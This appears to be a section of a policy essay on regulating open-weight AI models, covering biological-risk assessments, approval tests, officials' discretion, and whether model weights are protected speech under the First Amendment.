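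A regulator who relies on a single risk assessment might also test the wrong kind of model. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND. They agreed that producing such a weapon still took considerable expertise, but they focused on different kinds of model. The Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, and found that these could not yet create a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology.

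Tests can miss dangers, which is a reason to combine them with staged release, so that outsiders have time to find what the evaluators overlooked. The risk of missing a danger supports a class-wide ban only where one mistake could be catastrophic and few models in the class are harmless.

### A test that no open model can pass

A law could approve only models whose safeguards would survive a determined attempt to remove them. Because a little further training can often undo current safeguards, such a law would in effect ban almost every open-weight model, including harmless ones. Masnick makes a similar accusation in a headline, saying that Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants to forbid "everything that makes them good."

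Testing what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards avoids that result, because a small model like SmolLM2 has little dangerous ability to expose and would pass. A regulator could try a proposed test on models that are already public. If obviously harmless ones failed, the test would need changing.

Even a fair test might eventually block all open releases near the frontier if it set a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, because more of the best open models would exceed the limit as they improved. A limit that moved with the best closed models would block few open models, however dangerous the whole field became. Supporters of a ban on frontier models and supporters of marginal-risk tests mainly disagree about which limit to use, and better testing would not settle that. A fixed limit would still allow the release of weaker models, unlike a ban on all open weights.

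### The approver's power

In one respect, an approval system gives officials more power than a flat ban, which leaves them few decisions to make. Officials who grant approvals can favour one company, delay another or ask for something in return. The promises Anthropic made before the government lifted its June 2026 controls are an example.

Published criteria, deadlines and independent evaluators would limit such bargaining. An approval system with these protections would leave customers with open alternatives and give officials fewer chances to abuse their position. A system run like the unpublished White House framework could instead produce a short list of favoured publishers.

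### Whether model weights count as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which block speech before it is published. Congress has much more freedom to regulate weights if they aren't speech, but if they are, both a ban and a licensing system could be prior restraints.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, rather than to the source code that programmers write and read. The appeals panel in Bernstein's encryption case declined to extend its ruling to object code. Mark and Scher argue that nobody discusses a model's weights one parameter at a time, but engineers do read and debate the programs used to train it, so those programs probably are protected.

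Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion based on what a law targets. It considers a bill that would restrict the transmission of weights only when the developer could not certify that the model was safe enough. That bill targets what the weights can do, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind, even on source code.

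In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) offers developers more legal support, arguing that the First Amendment protects what AI systems write because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He also argues that it protects a company's choices of training data, aims and guardrails, much as it protects an editor's choices. His argument concerns outputs and design choices more than weight files, but a ban on a model would restrict both. Researchers who study a model's internals also learn directly from its weights, which weakens the claim that weights convey information only to machines.

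No binding decision settles the matter. A language model's developer might find it easier to show an expressive use than Defense Distributed did with its gun files, because the model mainly produces text.

If courts did treat weights as speech, the type of rule would matter. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order forbidding publication of a research paper, from an administrative one, such as a permit system with legal safeguards. Courts presume the classic kind is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to uphold an approval system for AI models as the administrative kind. A class-wide ban would probably be harder to defend, because it would offer no way to show that a particular model was harmless.

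*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes from this uncertainty that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. A censor may delay publication only for a short, fixed period before a court considers the matter, and the court must decide quickly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the law permits the restriction.

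These protections would curb several of the abuses that approval requirements invite. Officials could not block a release by leaving the application unanswered, and they would have to show a judge their evidence. Quick court review is particularly valuable for AI because a model can be obsolete before an ordinary lawsuit ends. Bernstein's case was still unresolved almost five years after he sued.

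But the *Freedman* protections conflict with the approval systems that Mark and Scher use as a template, which require a company to show that its product is safe. The protections also rest on the assumption that a wrong decision to allow publication does limited damage. If the law permits release when officials miss a deadline, a dangerous model could become public because an agency was short of staff. If the law forbids release until officials answer, delay has the same effect as a ban. Congress could set a short default review period for most models and a longer one, supervised by a judge, for models that show specified dangerous abilities in early tests.

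An agency would probably need Congress to act in any case. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency could license models, and they warn that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. Just Security's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) likewise describes only limited options for federal regulation of open weights under the Court's rulings. A statute that listed the dangerous abilities, the tests and the deadlines would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a broad grant of power to officials, and it would leave less opportunity for favouritism.
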